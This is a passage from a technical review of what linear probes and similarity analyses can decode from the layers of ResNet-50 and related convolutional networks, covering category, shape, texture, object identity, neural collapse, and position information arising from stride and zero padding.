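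Because the probes use pooled features, their errors don't show whether category can already be read from the full grid in an early layer. If a layer1 channel responds to vertical edges, its mean measures how much vertical edge the picture contains but not how the edges are arranged, so a bookcase and a picket fence could have similar means. Farrell and colleagues proved that the full grid gives a linear probe no advantage when every object appears at every position. But photographers tend to centre their subject, so a probe on ImageNet photographs could benefit from the arrangement, and the errors for the early blocks are best taken as upper limits. Alain and Bengio also report no probes on an untrained ResNet-50, so the table can't show how much of the early drop in error, from 0.99 to 0.88, came from training.

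### Other networks and other categories

Later work has found the same rise with depth in other ResNets. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and found that linear classifiers separated the classes steadily better from layer to layer. Using the same method on a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution, they found that separability fell over part of the early network. Separability has therefore risen steadily in the convolutional networks tested so far, but a network can learn to classify without this steady rise.

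The evidence is mixed on whether broad categories such as "animal" can be decoded at earlier layers than narrow ones such as "beagle". *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) probed ResNet-152, which has the same four stages and many more blocks. Accuracy on 300 ImageNet classes reached its maximum only at the end of the network, while accuracy on the split between animals and objects levelled off around layer 124, late in the third stage. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) probed ResNets for both narrow classes and the broader classes that contain them, and accuracy on both improved towards the top layer. Probes on intermediate layers were always worse at the broad classes than probes on the top layer, so the paper does not conclude that early layers hold enough information to recognize them. The two results are reasonably consistent, since layer 124 of 152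 is still deep in the network. A very coarse distinction may stop improving somewhat before the end, but neither study found a shallow layer from which it could be decoded as well as from a deep one.

*Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), an earlier study with the same kind of setup, used 300 pictures from each of 300 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, all from the training set. A network has already adjusted its weights to those pictures, so even the ones held out from the probe aren't new to it. Category may therefore be easier to read from its deepest layers for these pictures than for new photographs.

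The choice of training task matters more than any of these details. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) fitted linear classifiers at five depths of ResNet-50 to sort photographs from the Places205 collection into 205 scene classes. The three networks below differ only in how they were trained. The third was trained without labels to work out how the shuffled tiles of a picture fit together.

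| Training of the network | Scene accuracy at five depths, shallow to deep (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 14.8, 32.6, 42.1, 50.8, 52.5 |
| Places205 labels | 16.7, 32.3, 43.2, 54.7, 62.3 |
| Shuffled ImageNet tiles | 15.1, 28.8, 36.8, 41.2, 34.4 |

At the two shallowest depths, the networks score within four points of one another. The last step adds 7.6 points for the network trained to classify scenes and 1.7 points for the one trained to classify objects, but lowers the tile network's score by 6.8 points. On the object categories of another collection, VOC07, the last step again raises the ImageNet network's score, from 80.4 to 88.0, and lowers the tile network's, from 64.5 to 57.2. The late rise in Alain and Bengio's table is therefore not a general effect of depth. The deepest layers make the trained categories easier to decode, but other properties may become only slightly easier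 to decode there, or harder.

Category appears to become readable more abruptly in VGG-16, a convolutional network without shortcuts, than in ResNet-50. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on random samples of VGG-16's units to tell ten ImageNet categories apart. Trained and random weights gave nearly the same accuracy through about the first half of the network, and trained weights gave higher accuracy after that. ResNet-50's smoother curve may not be due to its shortcuts, because its classifiers used pooled channels instead of random units and had to distinguish a thousand categories, a much harder test than ten. The most useful part of the VGG-16 result is the comparison with random weights, which the ResNet-50 table lacks.

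### Category, or shape and texture

A probe that separates cars from chairs may be relying only on their outlines. Cars are long and low, while chairs are tall and full of gaps, so category and shape are correlated in ordinary photographs. Separating their effects requires images in which objects of different categories have the same shape.

Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used two such sets of greyscale pictures on plain backgrounds. Set A has 32 images and crosses two categories, animal and non-animal, with two shapes, elongated and compact. The elongated objects include a slug and a wooden spoon, and the compact ones include a guinea pig and a squash. Set B has 54 images and crosses six categories, such as tools and minerals, with nine types of shape. As a check, the researchers tried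 to predict shape and category from a simple description of the edges in each picture. They predicted shape with 87.5% accuracy in Set A and 69% in Set B, well above chance, but their accuracy for category was below chance in both sets.

They then ran the pictures through four ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50, and used representational similarity analysis rather than fitting probes. At each layer, this method computes a dissimilarity for every pair of pictures, equal to 1 minus the correlation between their activations. Volunteers had arranged the same pictures by similarity of shape and, separately, by similarity of meaning. A layer's correlation with category is high when the pairs that people judged similar in meaning also have similar activations. In Set A, the volunteers' two arrangements had a correlation of 0.48, so the analysis of that set removed the part that shape and category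 shared.

Shape mostly exceeded the threshold for statistical significance from the first layer on. Category stayed at or below the threshold through most of each network, rose over the last few layers and peaked in the final fully connected layer, the one that computes the class scores. For ResNet-50 the correlations in that layer were these:

| | Shape | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.498 | 0.221 |
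| Set B | 0.316 | 0.365 |

ResNet-50 ends up grouping pictures by category in a way that their shapes cannot explain. Shape still contributes to the similarity structure, and in Set A it accounts for more of that structure than category does.

The similarity analysis and Alain and Bengio's probes measure different things, so category can emerge late in the first and gradually in the second. Suppose a layer has 100 independent activations with equal variance, and one of them encodes category perfectly. A probe can put all its weight on that activation and make no mistakes. In the similarity analysis, the same activation contributes only 1% of the total variance, so it hardly affects which pictures count as alike. Category can therefore be decoded well before it dominates the similarities. The final layer is also a special case, because its 1,000 outputs are the class scores.

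Zeman and colleagues controlled shape and removed colour, but a greyscale photograph of an animal still shows fur and eyes, so texture could account for part of their category effect. *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) suggests that an object's surface strongly affects ResNet-50's accuracy. The experiment used 600 ImageNet photographs from 100 categories, altered step by step. ResNet-50 classified 91.0% of the original photographs correctly, and 90.3% when the object was cut out and placed on plain grey, so the background contributed little for these pictures. Accuracy fell to 32.2% when only a black figure of the object's outline and main internal edges remained. It fell to 1.6% in the last version, where the same figure was a clear patch in a fogged mirror, showing part of an unrelated scene.

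A score of 32.2% over 1,000 possible answers is far above chance, so outline and internal edges carry category information that the network's own readout can use. The drop from 90.3% somewhat overstates the role of texture, because black figures on grey are also unlike anything in the training photographs. In the mirror pictures, most of the loss of accuracy came from the fog, before any competing scene appeared. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures to encourage reliance on shape scored 21.3% on the black figures, worse than the ordinary ResNet-50.

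The same study fitted new category probes to the frozen features of seven networks, including ResNet-50. Probes trained on the black figures were only 1.33% to 12.21% accurate on the mirror pictures, where chance was 1%. The best probe trained on the mirror pictures reached 36.35%, using features from a self-supervised transformer. As with the figure-ground probes, weights fitted to one kind of picture can fail on another that needs different weights, so any claim that category is decodable from a layer also concerns a particular class of images.

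Ordinary photographs contain cues besides texture. Fröhlich and colleagues examined which CIFAR-100 classes their classifiers confused and found that the network distinguished tree species partly by seasonal colour. A probe for "maple" that relies on red leaves scores well on autumn photographs but is of little use for identifying maples in June.

### Three meanings of identity

Categories group objects by kind, and much of the literature moves from there to "identity" without saying which of three things it means.

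Strictly, identity refers to the individual object. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), a test collection for finding particular objects in large sets of photographs, treats indistinguishable real objects as one individual. Two new mugs from the same production line share an identity, but a mug with a different print does not. Some collections allow the colour to vary, and others count every variant of a product as the same, which brings identity close to narrow category. Telling a 2012 Volkswagen Polo from a 2012 BMW M3 is a test of narrow category, since thousands of cars of each model exist. The twelve computer models of the invented image set meet the strict definition, since every rendering of a model shows exactly the same object.

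For faces, identity means the person. Images of one person vary in ways that images of one mug don't, because a face changes with age, expression and haircut. Face recognition networks also usually learn from photographs labelled with the person's name, so training makes identity linearly readable, as it does category in an ImageNet network. Good decoding of identity from a face network therefore parallels Alain and Bengio's result for category, and is not evidence that an ImageNet network can tell one chair from another.

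In the third usage, identity means category. Muratore and colleagues describe information about "object identity" as emerging in the late layers of VGG-16, but the labels in that experiment are ImageNet categories, and different photographs in a category show different individuals. Their comparison data from rats do concern individual objects, each shown in many views. The two curves therefore measure different properties, and the VGG-16 experiment did not test whether late layers are good at telling individuals apart.

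Recognizing the category is enough to raise a probe's identity score above chance. To isolate identity, a researcher has to hold category fixed and test, for instance, whether the probe can identify which of the three cars a picture shows.

### How class training can weaken identity

Training on ImageNet labels does not require a network to distinguish two individuals of the same class, and it may push the network to represent them alike. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (Du, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, known as neural collapse (Papyan and others, 2020), in which the final-layer activations for all images of a class converge toward the class mean. This makes the classes easy to separate and filters out detail.

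Suppose a layer has just two activations, and the images show two cars and two chairs. The first activation averages +1 for cars and −1 for chairs. The second averages +1 for the first individual of each category and −1 for the second. Changes in position, viewpoint and background add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation. The best category probe uses the sign of the first activation, and the best identity probe uses the sign of the second. Each is correct with probability Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

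Suppose training keeps the category means at +1 and −1 and pulls the images of each category towards their mean. The table shows three ways this might happen. The ratio of the average to the spread determines each accuracy in the table.

| | Spread of first activation | Category accuracy | Individuals' averages on second activation | Spread of second activation | Identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
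| Before | 1 | 84% | ±1 | 1 | 84% |
| Everything shrinks alike | 0.2 | over 99.99% | ±0.2 | 0.2 | 84% |
| Identity shrinks more | 0.2 | over 99.99% | ±0.2 | 0.5 | 66% |
| Complete collapse | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the third row, category decoding becomes nearly perfect while identity decoding drops from 84% to 66%. Training has reduced the difference between the two cars fivefold, but the variation from position, viewpoint and background only twofold. In the last row, the two cars are indistinguishable, so identity decoding is at chance.

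The second row shows that pulling a class together need not make identity harder to decode. If the differences between individuals and the random variation around them shrink by the same factor, a probe can compensate with larger weights. (With a fixed penalty on large weights, the score would still drop, for the reason given earlier for ridge regression.) Tight clusters in the final layer are therefore not enough to show that identity is gone. Whether identity can still be decoded depends on how large the differences between individuals remain relative to all other variation within the class, and measuring that requires an identity probe.

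Collapse may also be incomplete in practice. Papyan and colleagues observed it on training images, in networks that kept training after classifying nearly all of those images correctly. A ResNet-50 that misclassifies about a quarter of new photographs cannot have mapped all of them close to the correct class mean. Du and colleagues offer indirect evidence for a loss of detail. When they matched recordings of human brain activity to the pictures people were viewing, intermediate layers of several networks worked 22% to 58% better than final layers. But brain recordings reflect contours, colour and much else, so the result doesn't show that information about identity in particular is lost.

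### Individual faces, layer by layer

The most detailed study of identity inside a ResNet is *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (Dhar, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), which examines a ResNet-101 trained to identify people from their faces. The researchers passed photographs and video frames of 3,531 people through the network and examined two convolutions in the later stages, the pooled activations, and the final fully connected layer of 512 numbers. At each point they estimated how much information the activations contain about the person's identity, age, sex and head direction.

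The measure called expressivity comes from a small neural network with two hidden layers, which learns to tell true pairs of activations and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. The better it does this, the higher the estimate of mutual information. Because this estimator is nonlinear and has limited capacity, the result is closer to usable information than to the true mutual information, and it can rise with depth in the network being decoded.

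Identity had lower expressivity than age, sex and head direction in the two convolutions, but it rose steeply between the pooled activations and the final layer. In that layer, identity and age were high, while sex and head direction were at their lowest. During training, identity generally rose in the final layer, and the other three declined after an early peak. This is what one would expect if training made the labelled property easier to decode at the expense of the others.

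Several features of the method make the identity curve less reliable than it looks. Apart from a normalization, the final layer computes weighted sums of the pooled activations, so nearly any linear readout of identity from the final layer could also be made from the pooled activations. The steep rise between the two must therefore largely reflect how easily the estimator finds the information. For the convolutions, Dhar and colleagues kept the grid but used only a few randomly chosen channels, 11 out of 1,024 in one case, which could make the measurements understate how much identity information is there. Both convolutions also lie inside residual blocks, so the measurements miss any information the shortcuts carry past them. Finally, the estimator received each person's identity as a single arbitrary number, and, as with the four-pixel ring, how a label is encoded can determine whether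 a limited decoder can predict it.

They also measured the network when it had been trained only on ImageNet, before any face training. Its final features expressed identity better than age, sex or head direction, a rare hint that an ImageNet ResNet retains differences between individuals of one kind. The evidence is weak because the measure favours properties with many possible values: identity among 3,531 people can carry up to 11.8 bits, while sex carries at most one. Most of the images were video frames, and frames from the same video may share lighting and background, which could also have raised the result for identity.

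Other studies of face networks confirm that identity can be decoded from the top of the network and that information about other properties remains. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) used 1,400 rendered faces, with each identity shown from five viewpoints and under two kinds of lighting. The network's 512 outputs separated the identities almost perfectly, but within each identity's cluster the images formed separate groups by lighting. The network was trained to label identity, and these groups would have merged if training had removed all variation within each identity. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) predicted facial attributes from hidden layers of networks trained only on identity, with accuracy less than three percentage points below that of networks trained directly on the attributes.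 Both results are evidence that a network can keep a good deal of information that its training labels don't require.

### Individual objects

Little layer-by-layer evidence exists for objects other than faces. No well-known study appears to have trained linear identity probes on every block of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with category held fixed, and the two best recent sources on individual objects use only the final features.

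In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 without labels on video from head-mounted cameras. One version learned from whole frames, each treated separately. The other learned from the region around the wearer's estimated gaze and was trained to produce similar activations for moments up to three seconds apart. They then froze both networks and fitted linear probes for categories and individual objects. Among the datasets, ToyBox and COIL100 show individual objects in different positions and orientations, and Core50 mainly tests whether a probe still works when the background changes.

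| Probe accuracy (%) | Whole frames | Gaze region over time |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 49.50 | 49.58 |
| ToyBox, individual objects | 89.75 | 92.61 |
| COIL100, individual objects | 64.53 | 80.12 |
| Core50, individual objects | 22.82 | 28.26 |

The change in training did not affect ImageNet category decoding but improved identity decoding on all three collections, by more than 15 points on COIL100. Category and identity decoding can therefore change separately in networks with the same architecture. The improvement in identity decoding is consistent with neural collapse. Over three seconds, a camera mostly sees the same objects from slightly different angles, so this training makes the representations of one object's views more similar, whereas training on class labels does this for different objects in the same class. But the two versions differ in image region as well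 as in the use of time, and neither learned from class labels, so the comparison doesn't measure how much identity information an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 loses.

The ILIAS benchmark tests how well a network's final features identify individual objects. It contains 4,715 photographs of 1,000 objects, from statues to toys, mixed with about 100 million other images. Given one picture of an object, a system ranks the whole collection by similarity of final features. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if every photograph of the object comes before all others and near zero for a random ranking. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels scored 1.7, and one trained on the same pictures without labels, by a method called DINO, scored 2.9. The best of the newer models, a large transformer trained on ten billion pictures with text, scored 20.8.

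Neural collapse would predict the gap between 1.7 and 2.9, since only the first network had class labels to pull individuals of the same class together. The support is weak, because both scores are very low and the two training methods differ in other ways. Many of the photographs show the object small, partly hidden or in clutter, and a system that could tell the same objects apart on a plain background would fail on them.

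Ranking by raw similarity is also a harsher test than a probe, because it gives every direction in the features its existing weight. Identity could be present on a small scale but masked by larger differences between categories or backgrounds, as in the second row of the collapse table. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues partly tested for this by training a single linear layer on top of each frozen network, using a million pictures of other objects with fine-grained or individual labels, and repeating the search. The best transformer's score rose from 20.8 to 31.3. The ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels rose from 1.7 to 1.8, and the DINO ResNet-50 stayed at 2.9, so reweighting learned from other objects recovered almost nothing from the final features of either ResNet-50. A probe trained on the test objects themselves might still do better, and so might one on layer3, where class training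 is less likely to have drawn individuals together.

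## Position in the image

A position probe has to use the information that a category probe leaves out, because the category output should be the same wherever the object lies. Linear probes have recovered position even from activations after global average pooling, which removes the spatial grid at the end of the last block. This is mostly due to effects at the edges of the image.

### Two meanings of position

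The position labels of the invented image set give the object's place in the frame. Much of the literature on "position information" instead measures the grid location that a feature vector comes from. The output of layer4 has 49 locations, with a vector of 2,048 numbers at each. If a probe can predict from those numbers alone that a vector came from the top row, then the vector encodes its grid location, even if the image contains no object.

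A layer can encode an object's position even if no single activation encodes its own location in the grid. For example, a channel might have the value 1 where there is an object and 0 elsewhere. A 1 from the top left is identical to a 1 from the bottom right, but a linear probe on the whole grid can still find the object by weighting each activation by its coordinate, as in the four-pixel example. The probe gets the position from the order in which the activations are listed.

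This readout can misjudge distance when objects differ in how strongly they activate the channel. Suppose the channel's values add up to 1 for a car and 0.5 for a shoe, with coordinates measured from the centre of the grid. A car two steps to the right of centre gives a weighted sum of 2, but a shoe in the same place gives 1, so the probe gets the side right but not the distance. An exact linear readout requires some combination of channels whose total response is the same for every object. A linear probe can therefore read position better from one layer than from another, even when both have intact grids.

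Global average pooling discards the spatial order of the feature vectors. A probe can then recover the object's position only if the object produces different feature vectors in different places.

### The ideal case

Under ideal conditions they don't. Let x[t] be the activation at location t in a row of n locations, and join the ends of the row into a ring so that it has no border. A convolution with filter f gives

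y[t] = Σⱼ f[j] x[t − j].

Now shift the input by a steps, so that x′[t] = x[t − a]. The new output is

y′[t] = Σⱼ f[j] x′[t − j] = Σⱼ f[j] x[t − a − j] = y[t − a].

The output also shifts by *a* steps, which is translation equivariance. In two dimensions and with several channels, the sum has more terms, but the argument is the same. ReLU and the batch normalization of a trained network apply the same function at every location, so they preserve equivariance. If r(x) shifts along with x, then so does x + r(x). A stack of residual blocks at stride 1 is therefore equivariant on the ring.

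Averaging the shifted output gives

(1/n) Σₜ y′[t] = (1/n) Σₜ y[t − a] = (1/n) Σₜ y[t],

because the second sum adds the same n numbers as the third, starting from a different one. The pooled activations are invariant to translation. They are identical for every position of the object, so no decoder of any kind can recover it.

A Fourier transform writes a channel of *n* values as its mean plus waves of different frequencies. Shifting the channel by *a* steps multiplies the coefficient of the wave with *k* cycles by e^(−2πi*ka*/*n*), which moves the wave without changing its size. For the mean, *k* is zero and the factor is 1, so the shift leaves it unchanged. Pooling discards position because it keeps only the mean, and position is encoded entirely in the waves.

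*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) used this split to locate category information in a ResNet, replacing the channel means of one picture's activations with those of another. Until the last few blocks, this swap did not change the predicted class. Right before pooling, it made the network predict the second picture's class 93% of the time. Swapping everything except the means showed the opposite pattern. Category evidence thus starts in the spatial pattern and ends up in the means, which pooling preserves. In the ideal case, the means could not encode position.

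### Stride

ResNet-50 has five layers with stride 2, and these break shift equivariance. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives a minimal example. Max pooling over neighbouring pairs at stride 2 turns the row 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 3, 5. Shifting the row by one place gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which pools to 2, 4, 6, and no shift turns the first result into the second. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that activation functions such as ReLU also break equivariance for shifts by a fraction of a grid step.

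The effect of stride can remain after averaging. For example, the filter (1, 1, 1) at stride 2 on a ring of eight locations gives four outputs, each the sum of an even location and its two neighbours. A single 1 at location 4 enters only the sum centred there, so the mean output is 0.25. A single 1 at location 5 enters the sums centred on 4 and 6, so the mean is 0.5. The mean therefore depends on whether the 1 is at an odd or an even location, although the ring has no border. A window two locations wide at stride 2 would count every location exactly once. VGG networks pool with windows of that kind, whereas the stride-2 windows in ResNets mostly overlap.

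This difference may explain a puzzle in Biscione and Bowers's *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021). They trained networks to recognize small objects at one place near the left edge of a black 224-pixel frame, then tested the same objects all over the frame. Starting from random weights, VGG-16 with added global average pooling showed 98% invariance. ResNet-50, which includes this pooling by default, did poorly, and its accuracy across the frame formed a checkerboard. Biscione and Bowers suspected stride but couldn't say why pooling worked in one network and not in the other. In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues counted the paths by which each input pixel can affect the output. In ResNets, these counts formed a checkerboard across neighbouring pixels. VGG-19 showed the same pattern only after they widened its pooling windows from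 two locations to three.

*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) found that trained VGG models also keep their predicted class under small shifts more often than standard ResNets of comparable accuracy. The gap is smaller for ResNets that blur their feature maps before subsampling them. VGG isn't perfectly invariant, though. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), the accuracy of a VGG network with global average pooling peaked at shifts that were multiples of the pooling stride and dipped between them.

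But stride can supply only limited position information. The network halves the resolution five times, a factor of 32, so apart from border effects, moving an object by 32 pixels shifts the layer4 map by exactly one step and leaves the pooled activations unchanged. The pooled activations can therefore show where the object lies within a 32-pixel cell, but not which cell it is in. The nine positions in the invented set are 64 pixels apart, so stride can't help a probe distinguish them after pooling.

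### Borders and zero padding

Borders have no such limit. In a blank picture, reduced to a row of five locations that all have the value 1, nothing distinguishes one location from another. The table shows what happens when a filter is applied repeatedly to this row, each time with a zero added at both ends. One filter adds up a location and both its neighbours, and the other adds up a location and its left neighbour.

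| | Filter (1, 1, 1) | Left neighbour and itself |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 25, 22, 13 | 1, 4, 7, 8, 8 |
| After four layers | 35, 60, 69, 60, 35 | 1, 5, 11, 15, 16 |

In the first column, the first layer marks only the two end locations. After the second layer, the value 8 also marks the locations next to them. The filter at these locations doesn't cover a padded zero, but it covers an end location whose value the padding changed in the first layer. The mark spreads inward in this way by one location per layer. A symmetric filter leaves the same mark on both sides, so the values give the distance to the nearest border but don't distinguish left from right. The lopsided filter in the second column does distinguish them, and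 after four layers its values rise steadily from left to right.

Alsallakh and colleagues observed this spread in a trained traffic-light detector. They gave it an input of zeros and averaged the channels of each layer. The first map was uniform, and the second was uniform except for a rim one location wide. In later layers the rim grew thicker and its marks moved inward. Such marks can impair detection. The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% when the light lay in an affected band near the top of the image, but a high score when they moved the scene up or down.

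The patch widths calculated earlier determine how far the border's effect can spread in ResNet-50. A location in the output of layer2 depends on a patch 91 pixels wide, so the border can affect only locations within about 45 pixels of it. By the end of layer3 the patch is 267 pixels wide, which is wider than the picture, so the border can affect every location.

The usual image size also makes the padding uneven. When a 3 by 3 filter with stride 2 and one ring of zeros moves across a grid of even width, its first position covers the padding on the left, but its last position does not reach the padding on the right. Alsallakh and colleagues note that a 224-pixel input causes this at every downsampling layer of a ResNet, so the zeros take effect only at the top and left. The average filters near those layers were asymmetric. Training on 225-pixel images, which makes the padding even, reduced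 the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

Some of ResNet-50's filters respond specifically to the padding. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) recorded each filter's values along the four borders and in the centre of the map. They counted a filter as padding-aware if its border values were distinctive even compared with those at the strongest edges inside the picture. They examined the first convolution and the 3 by 3 convolution of every block.

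| Part of ResNet-50 | Padding-aware filters, block by block | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | – | 0 |
| layer1 | 4, 3, 0 | 7 |
| layer2 | 0, 10, 1, 3 | 14 |
| layer3 | 0, 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 |
| layer4 | 2, 30, 8 | 40 |

The 81 filters make up 2.0% of those examined. In layer2, layer3 and layer4, many or most of them are in the second block, right after the block that halves the grid. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that explicit information about the border gets lost or mixed with other signals over several layers, so later layers detect the border again. They warn that the test is less reliable on small grids, so the count for layer4 is the least certain. About three quarters of the padding-aware filters in the networks they studied respond to a single border, which is what a readout needs to distinguish left from right. When they replaced the zeros in the padding with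 a mirror image of the map's own edge, the filters they inspected no longer singled out the border. They also found a filter that was active along the second row from the top, out of reach of the padding, and became inactive after the same change. This filter corresponds to the 8 in the table above.

Borders also affect objects directly. An inner pixel enters nine sums of a 3 by 3 filter, while a corner pixel enters only four. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch at the top left or the bottom right of a picture and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding, ReLU and global max pooling, and it separated the cases perfectly. A filter can do this, for example, by shifting every value one step to the left. An object at the left edge then falls outside the frame, leaving a maximum of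 0, while an object at the right edge stays inside.

Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that convolution without padding is the most open to this kind of exploitation, whereas studies of grid location find that removing the padding removes much of the information. These results are compatible because they concern different meanings of position. Without padding, the filter (1, 1, 1) turns a row of five ones into 3, 3, 3, so nothing in the output marks the border. But if the row contains a single 1 and four zeros, the 1 enters one sum when it is at the end of the row and three when it is in the middle, so the mean of the outputs still depends on where the object is.

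A network will use position in the image as a cue if doing so helps on the training data. Kayhan and van Gemert trained small networks to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one, and always put one arrangement near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on new images of the same kind and 8.4% when the two arrangements swapped positions. With padding that adds enough zeros for every filter weight to reach every pixel, and so treats all locations equally, accuracy was 89.7% on both.

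### A coordinate map from frozen features

These mechanisms make grid location available in principle. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether it can be decoded from ordinary classifiers. They froze networks trained on ImageNet, took feature maps from five depths, resized them all to 28 by 28 and stacked them. They then trained a single 3 by 3 convolution on this stack to output a coordinate map, such as one that rises evenly from left to right. The target map was the same for every picture. Because resizing and convolution are both linear, the readout amounts to a linear probe on a small neighbourhood, with the same weights at every location. The readout used no padding, so padding at that stage could not supply position information.

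They trained the readout on 10,533 photographs and tested it on another collection. The scores are rank correlations between the predicted and true maps, so a score of 1 means that both maps rank the locations in the same order.

| Map to predict | Readout on pixels alone | On VGG-16 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | .012 | .742 | .933 |
| Top to bottom | .131 | .816 | .951 |
| High in the centre, low at the edges | −.001 | .814 | .936 |
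| Horizontal stripes | −.001 | .405 | .534 |

With ResNet-152, the average error of the left-to-right map was 0.084 of the image's width, or about 19 pixels out of 224. Without the network, it was 0.251, the error one gets by always guessing the middle.

The same readout scored .987 with ResNet-152 on an entirely black picture, so regularities in photographs, such as sky at the top, can't explain the result. Any differences between locations in a black picture must come from the network. The lower scores for stripes suggest that the features vary smoothly across the frame, since a weighted sum of a few smooth ramps can't easily rise and fall several times.

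The experiment uses only the readout without a network as a baseline and does not test a network with random weights. It therefore shows that the features of ResNet-152 encode grid location, but not that ImageNet training caused this. It also pools evidence from five depths, so it does not show how well location can be decoded from each layer of a ResNet.

Islam and colleagues tested single depths on VGG-16. For the left-to-right map, the correlation rose steadily over the five depths, from .101 through .344, .472 and .610 to .657. The number of channels also rose, from 64 to 512, so the deeper readouts had more inputs. Only the last two depths, with 512 channels each, had equal inputs, and between them the correlation rose from .610 to .657. A rise with depth would be expected if information about the border spreads inward layer by layer, since the padding doesn't reach most locations near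 the input. But VGG-16 has no shortcuts, so these results can't replace a layer-by-layer measurement on a ResNet.

The evidence on padding also comes from VGG-16, because removing the padding from a ResNet gives x and r(x) different sizes. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the trained VGG-16, the correlation for the left-to-right map fell from .742 to .381. Part of this fall may be due to disrupting weights that had adapted to padded maps.

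Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They trained a five-layer VGG network separately with each kind of padding and applied the same readout to its last layer. The correlation was .406 with zeros, .296 with values wrapped round from the opposite edge, .212 with mirrored values and .204 with no padding. Zero padding is a major source of information about grid location in these networks, though apparently not the only one. Wrapping joins opposite edges, but the left and right edges of a photograph rarely match, and the sudden change where they meet can itself mark the border.

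The readout also scores higher when it combines more neighbouring locations. On VGG-16, a 1 by 1 readout, which uses one location at a time, scored .542, a 3 by 3 readout .742 and a 7 by 7 readout .828. A single feature vector therefore contains less information about its location than the vector combined with its surroundings.

### Position after global average pooling

An object's position can still be recoverable after averaging if feature vectors vary with location. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) first tested whether a network can learn to preserve position. They pasted small photographs into one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last convolution had one output channel per cell, and each channel's mean was the score for its cell. Accuracy was 100% on 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids.

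The cells are 32 pixels apart, the total stride of a standard ResNet-18, so stride alone can't account for this, but the border can. Padding with mirrored or repeated values also gave 100%, which suggests that a network trained to find position can use almost any irregularity at the border, even though mirrored padding leaves much less of a trace in a network trained on categories.

They then trained a second version that shuffles the pooled channels at random before a final linear layer. Because the order keeps changing, the linear layer can't learn weights specific to particular channels. A fixed reordering would make no difference, because the layer could learn its weights in the new order. They did the same for a network trained to classify photographs into ten categories. The table gives accuracies with zero padding, in percent.

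| Grid | Chance for position | Position | Position, shuffled | Category | Category, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the order of the channels and category largely doesn't. The conclusion about position is almost unavoidable, because once pooling has removed the spatial grid, only the channels are left to encode anything, and a readout normally has to treat different channels differently.

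The contrast with category is less secure. Shuffling leaves the sum S of the pooled activations unchanged, and a network trained with shuffling can learn to encode the answer in S. With three classes, for example, the scores 0, S − 1 and 2S − 3 select the first class when S is below 1, the second when it is between 1 and 2, and the third when it is above 2. Sorting pictures into nine or ten ranges of one number is feasible, but 49 ranges leave little room for error. Every row of the table has ten categories, while the number of positions grows from 9 to 49, where accuracy after shuffling is lowest (21.4%, still ten times chance). In the top row, where the numbers of classes nearly match, position scores higher than category after shuffling (78.8% against 73.6%), although it has fallen further. The steep decline on larger grids may therefore be due more to the number of answers than to a difference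 in how networks encode "what" and "where".

All of these networks learned position as their task. For a network trained to name objects, the relevant experiment is in the paper's supplement. Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, applied a trainable 1 by 1 convolution to its last feature map and averaged the result to get one score per cell. This looks like a probe on the full grid, but it is equivalent to a linear probe on the pooled activations. Let z(u) be the feature vector at location u, out of N locations. The 1 by 1 convolution computes Wz(u) + b at each location, with the same W and b everywhere. The average of its outputs is

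(1/N) Σᵤ [Wz(u) + b] = W [(1/N) Σᵤ z(u)] + b = Wz̄ + b,

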